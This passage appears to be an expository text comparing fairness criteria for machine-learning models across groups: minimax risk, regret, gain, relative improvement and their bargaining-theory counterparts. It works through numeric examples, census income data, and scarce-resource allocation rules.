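Unlike a reward score, an error rate has a definite zero, so a developer can compare error rates across groups. But as an earlier example showed, under the minimax rule a hard-to-predict group can determine which model everyone gets, even if the choice hardly affects that group. The alternatives compare each group's result with a simple baseline, with the best result the model class could achieve for that group, or with both.

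### Subtracting the noise

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) illustrate the problem in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* with two groups and squared loss. The outcome is always 0.1 in group 1, and is 0 or 1 with equal chance in group 2. The model's prediction must be one of two constants.

| Prediction for everyone | Risk of group 1 | Risk of group 2 | Regret of group 1 | Regret of group 2 |
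|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

The minimax rule picks 0.6 over 0.3 because the highest group risk is then 0.26 rather than 0.29. Choosing 0.6 lowers group 2's risk by 0.03 but raises group 1's by 0.21. Of group 2's risk, 0.25 is the variance of a coin flip, which no prediction can reduce. Regret excludes this variance, so minimising the largest regret picks 0.3.

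The same difference appears in the guarantees. Suppose two groups have the same average outcome, with variances of 1 and 10, and the model class contains a model that predicts this average. With enough data, the regret rule guarantees that the first group's risk will be close to 1, while the minimax rule guarantees only that it won't be much above 10.

Minimising the largest regret takes little extra work. The algorithm works like MinimaxFair's game, except that the regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × regret). It also needs one more training run per group to find that group's best model. Regret can be easier to estimate, because subtracting two models' losses on the same people cancels much of the noise. With squared loss and a convex class, the error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n. By contrast, Agarwal and Zhang prove that in some of these cases the minimax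 rule's excess risk can shrink no faster than about 1/√n.

### Four rules, four slopes

*Maximin Relative Improvement* sets regret beside two measures that start from a baseline h₀, such as predicting the average outcome for everyone. If hₖ* is the group-best model for group k, the three measures are:

gain = Rₖ(h₀) − Rₖ(h)

regret = Rₖ(h) − Rₖ(hₖ*)

relative improvement = [Rₖ(h₀) − Rₖ(h)] / [Rₖ(h₀) − Rₖ(hₖ*)]

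A developer can maximise the smallest gain, minimise the largest regret or maximise the smallest relative improvement. The paper proposes the third rule. Relative improvement is 0% at the baseline, 100% when a group gets its group-best model, and negative when the group does worse than at the baseline. In linear regression, it is the share of a group's variation in outcomes that the common model explains, divided by the share that the group's own best model would explain.

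A model with a single slope shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose the model predicts β times a feature x, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The outcome is x plus noise of variance 1 in group 1, and 3x plus noise of variance 10 in group 2. The risks are

(β − 1)² + 1 and (β − 3)² + 10

and the baseline, β = 0, has risks of 2 and 19.

| Rule | Slope | Risks | Gains | Relative improvements |
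|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax (smallest largest risk) | 3 | 5 and 10 | −3 and 9 | −300% and 100% |
| Smallest largest regret | 2 | 2 and 11 | 0 and 8 | 0% and 89% |
| Largest smallest relative improvement | 1.5 | 1.25 and 12.25 | 0.75 and 6.75 | 75% and 75% |
| Largest smallest gain | 1 | 1 and 14 | 1 and 5 | 100% and 56% |

The minimax rule gives group 2 its own best slope and leaves group 1 with two and a half times its baseline risk. If group 2's noise had a variance of 1 instead of 10, the minimax slope would be 2 and the other slopes would stay the same. The gain rule favors group 1 instead. Group 1 can gain at most 1, so the rule gives it that full amount, although group 2 could gain as much as 9.

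### Ten times as much to gain

The paper's main example uses linear regression to predict the logarithm of income from age for full-time workers in North Dakota, with data from the 2018 American Community Survey. Age is much more informative about the income of non-white workers, whose best line lowers their risk by about ten times as much as white workers' best line lowers theirs.

Minimising the largest regret gives relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers. If white workers' achievable gain is one unit, non-white workers' is ten. White workers then fall short of their best by 1.74 units and non-white workers by about 1.8, so the two regrets are equal apart from rounding. White workers' shortfall is larger than the one unit they could gain from the use of age, so they would be better off with a model that ignored age.

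The relative rule gives both groups 57% of their achievable gain. Compared with the regret solution, white workers gain about 1.3 units per person and non-white workers lose 2.5. The average loss still falls if white workers make up more than about two-thirds of the workforce, as they do in North Dakota. But making predictions less accurate for non-white workers and more accurate for white workers is right only if a percentage point of achievable gain matters equally in both groups, however many units it represents. Someone who thinks a unit of error matters equally whoever bears it has no reason to prefer this rule.

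One argument for the relative rule doesn't depend on that judgement. If the model class contains the baseline, the rule leaves no group worse off than the baseline does. The baseline's relative improvement is 0% for every group, so the largest achievable minimum is at least 0%. The same reasoning applies to the gain rule, but not to regret or raw error.

To see how common such imbalances are, the researchers repeated the comparison in all 50 states. They divided workers by sex or by race and used one feature at a time: age, education, being married or being the householder. The ratio of the two groups' achievable gains was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of the 400 cases, and in 26% one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. In Hawaii, age was 3.48 times as useful for white workers as for non-white workers, and the regret rule gave white workers 78% of their achievable gain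 and non-white workers 24% of theirs. In North Dakota, education was about three times as useful for women as for men, and the rule gave women 58% of their achievable gain and men −28% of theirs.

These are among the most extreme of 400 comparisons, and some states have few non-white workers, so part of the imbalance may be sampling error. Using a single feature also increases the imbalance. With all four features, the ratio between white and non-white workers rises from 0.10 to 0.32 in North Dakota and is close to even in California, at 1.14.

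The paper's convergence guarantee also depends on the size of the achievable gains. Under standard conditions, the smallest relative improvement on new data is within a constant times

1/(Δ√n)

of the best possible, where n is the smallest group's sample size and Δ is the smallest achievable gain of any group. The dependence on n matches earlier results for regret, but dividing by Δ adds a cost. If the smallest achievable gain were a tenth as large, the same guarantee would take about 100 times as much data. If no model beats the baseline for some group, its relative improvement is undefined.

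### Groups as bargainers

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how people should share the benefits of an agreement. The paper applies it by treating each group as a player whose utility is the negative of its risk. The baseline is the disagreement point, the outcome if the players fail to agree. Each player's ideal outcome is its group-best model. Every rule then matches a known solution to the bargaining problem, provided the loss and the model class are convex.

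| Quantity the rule optimises | Bargaining solution | Can extra noise in one group change the choice? | Can rescaling one group's loss change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest risk | Rawlsian | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest gain | Egalitarian | No | Yes |
| Largest regret | Equal loss | No | Yes |
| Smallest relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | No |
| Product of the gains | Nash | No | No |

In the slope example, the Nash solution is a slope of about 1.27, with gains of 0.93 and 6.

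The last column concerns scale invariance, the main axiom in favour of relative improvement. If group 2's loss were multiplied by four, the regret rule's slope would change from 2 to 2.33, while the relative rule's would stay at 1.5. Scale invariance would be useful in cases like speech recognition, where losses aren't comparable across languages. It is less attractive when losses are already in comparable units, such as wrong decisions per person, because it discards information about how much is at stake.

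The paper groups raw error with gain and regret as "absolute-scale" rules that differ only in their reference points. The third column shows that the choice of reference point matters, because a group's noise cancels out of gain and regret but not out of raw error.

For two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies four axioms: efficiency, equal treatment of the players, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Individual monotonicity means that a group can't end up worse off when the class of models grows and the other group's best achievable risk stays the same. The Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives instead of individual monotonicity, so removing unselected models never changes which model is selected. With three or more groups, no solution satisfies all four of the Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms. In that case, the paper breaks ties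 lexicographically and weakens the monotonicity axiom.

Gain and regret guarantee only weak efficiency, so they may select a model that another model beats for one group and matches for the rest. Strictly convex losses prevent this, as they do for the minimax rule.

### When a larger class changes the measure

In the earlier three-class example, a richer class produced better models. A richer class can also change how a model scores under a rule, even if the model stays the same, because regret and relative improvement both depend on the group-best model in the class. Agarwal and Zhang's second example shows this effect. The table uses their numbers, with 0.01 in place of their small ε.

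| Model | Risk of group 1 | Risk of group 2 | Regrets if the class is B and C | Regrets if the class is A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | – | 0 and 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.01 and 0 | 0.51 and 0 |

Suppose a lender uses model C. Adding A to the class raises group 1's regret from 0.01 to 0.51, although nobody's prediction changes. If randomising is not allowed, adding A also switches the regret rule's choice from C to B, even though the lender never uses A. The switch lowers group 1's risk by 0.01 and raises group 2's by 0.50. The minimax rule selects C with or without A in the class, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

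With a baseline risk of 1 for both groups, group 1's relative improvement under C also changes, falling from 98% to 49%, although the relative rule still chooses C. The larger regret is still informative, since it means that group 1 could have had perfect predictions. But an auditor who reports a low regret has to say which models the class contained, because even a poor model can have low regret if the class contains nothing much better.

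The paper overstates individual monotonicity when it describes it as a guarantee that richer model classes benefit every group. Suppose one model gives two groups a gain of 1 each, the most either can get. Then a new model is added that gives group 1 a gain of 2 and group 2 a gain of 0, and the two models can be mixed. The relative rule now uses the new model a third of the time, which gives gains of 1.33 and 0.67. Group 2 loses a third of its gain because group 1's best achievable gain rose. The axiom allows this because it protects a group only when the other's best achievable risk is unchanged. The regret rule would halve group 2's gain, while the gain rule would leave both groups at 1.

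### Past neglect in the baseline

The simplest argument for using raw error is that it measures the mistakes people experience. A missed cancer harms a patient just as much when every other model would have missed it too. Raw error is also the only one of these measures for which the worst group's value is an upper bound on the average error, however the mix of groups changes.

Measuring gains from a baseline can also carry past neglect of a group into the comparison. Suppose the baseline is an existing system with errors of 0.10 on group 1 and 0.40 on group 2, and a new model lowers them to 0.08 and 0.35. Group 2 has gained 0.05 and group 1 only 0.02, so the gain rule gives priority to group 1, although group 2's error is more than four times as high. The 2026 paper recommends a baseline that uses no features and advises against a model that already reflects a compromise between groups.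 It allows an existing system if the system has a clear interpretation, and acknowledges that a different baseline generally leads to a different solution.

Regret needs no baseline, but neglect can also affect the lowest achievable error. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. If the noise exists because lenders rarely served these people and so recorded little about them, regret subtracts a harm that a regulator would want to see, while raw error includes it. A developer can report both numbers. High error with low regret suggests collecting better data or trying a richer model class, while high regret suggests that the problem is sharing one model across groups.

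### Estimating the frontier from samples

All these rules assume the developer knows each group's risk under every model. Fallah and colleagues study the case where a developer has to estimate a linear model for two groups from limited data. Their fairness-accuracy frontier resembles the Pareto front, but it considers the gap between the two groups' errors as well as the errors themselves. A model is on the frontier if no other model is better on one of these three criteria without being worse on another.

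Treating the gap as a separate objective to minimize can put models on the frontier that are worse for both groups. In the slope example, a slope of 4.25 is on the frontier because it gives both groups a risk of about 11.56, so the gap is zero. Yet a slope of 3 gives lower risks of 5 and 10. This can't happen if each group's best model gives that group a risk no higher than the other group's. For linear regression, that condition holds when the difference in noise between the groups is no larger than the added risk from using the other group's best model. Here the noise differs by 9 and the added risk is only 4. The same imbalance explains why the minimax rule gave group 2 its own best slope.

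When the condition holds, a developer can reach every point on the frontier by weighting one group by λ and the other by 1 − λ. Estimation error affects the groups unevenly. With equal weights, the best slope in the example is 2. If the estimate is 2.1, group 1's risk rises by 0.21 and group 2's falls by 0.19, but the weighted average rises by only 0.01. A developer who checked only the average would miss the changes in the two groups' risks, which are each about twenty times as large.

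Fallah and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of observations between the groups. If the developer already knows how the features are distributed, and each group's features are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the best ratio is about

n₁/n₂ = (λ × σ₁ × ρ₁) / ((1 − λ) × σ₂ × ρ₂)

where σ is the standard deviation of a group's noise and ρ that of its features. With equal weights, the slope example calls for about 3.2 times as many observations from group 2. If the developer has to estimate the feature distributions too, there is a second source of error, which grows with the squared distance between the groups' best coefficients. Equal samples keep this second part smallest when the features have similar tails. In simulations, the best split moved towards half and half as the groups' coefficients grew further apart.

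Another bound limits the estimation error for all values of the weight λ at once, and it shrinks as 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the two groups' sample sizes. A developer can therefore fit models for many weights and choose among them afterwards without losing the guarantee. But a small sample from either group weakens the bound for the whole frontier.

### When there are only so many places

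A group that is hard to predict causes a different problem when a model allocates something scarce. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study decisions with a strict limit on places, such as which patients get a specialist appointment. They define a group's success rate as the number of places that go to members who turn out to need them, divided by the size of the group. Max-min fairness maximises the lowest success rate.

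Suppose there are 100 places and two equally large groups. Half of the people the model ranks highest in group 1 need a place, but only 1% of those it ranks highest in group 2 do, because it has so little information about that group. Giving every place to group 1 produces 50 successes, meaning places that go to people who need them. Max-min fairness equalises the two groups' successes, so it gives about 98 places to group 2 and two to group 1, for about two successes in total. As the model's information about group 2 gets worse, the total approaches zero. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, for groups with such an information gap, max-min fairness generally gives the less-known group at least as many places per person as the better-known one.

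In one of the paper's simulations, the groups had equal rates of need and there were places for 1% of the population. The paper gives the results per 1,000 people, but its proportions imply that they are per 10,000. About 235 of every 100,000 people needed a place, and the table shows how many of them received one.

| Rule | Share of places for the better-known group | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Most successes overall | 100% | 16 |
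| Proportional fairness | About 50% | 13 |
| Max-min fairness | Slightly over 25% | 11 |

In another simulation, with different distributions and places for 15% of the population, max-min fairness produced only about 8% fewer successes than the unconstrained rule.

Proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' success rates, with larger groups counting for more. It is a version of the Nash solution in which the disagreement point is that nobody gets a place. In the example with 100 places, proportional fairness gives 50 to each group, which produces about 25 successes. With two equally large groups and a well-calibrated model, it always achieves at least half as many successes as the unconstrained rule.

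Bachmat and Livni Navon also propose achievable equal opportunity, which divides each group's success rate by the rate it would have if it received all the places, and requires these fractions to be equal. If the baseline is that nobody gets a place, the fraction is the group's relative improvement. In the example, the rule again gives each group 50 places, because either group could then reach half of what it would achieve with all 100. With m groups, the rule keeps at least 1/m of the successes possible without the constraint, and in some cases hardly more.
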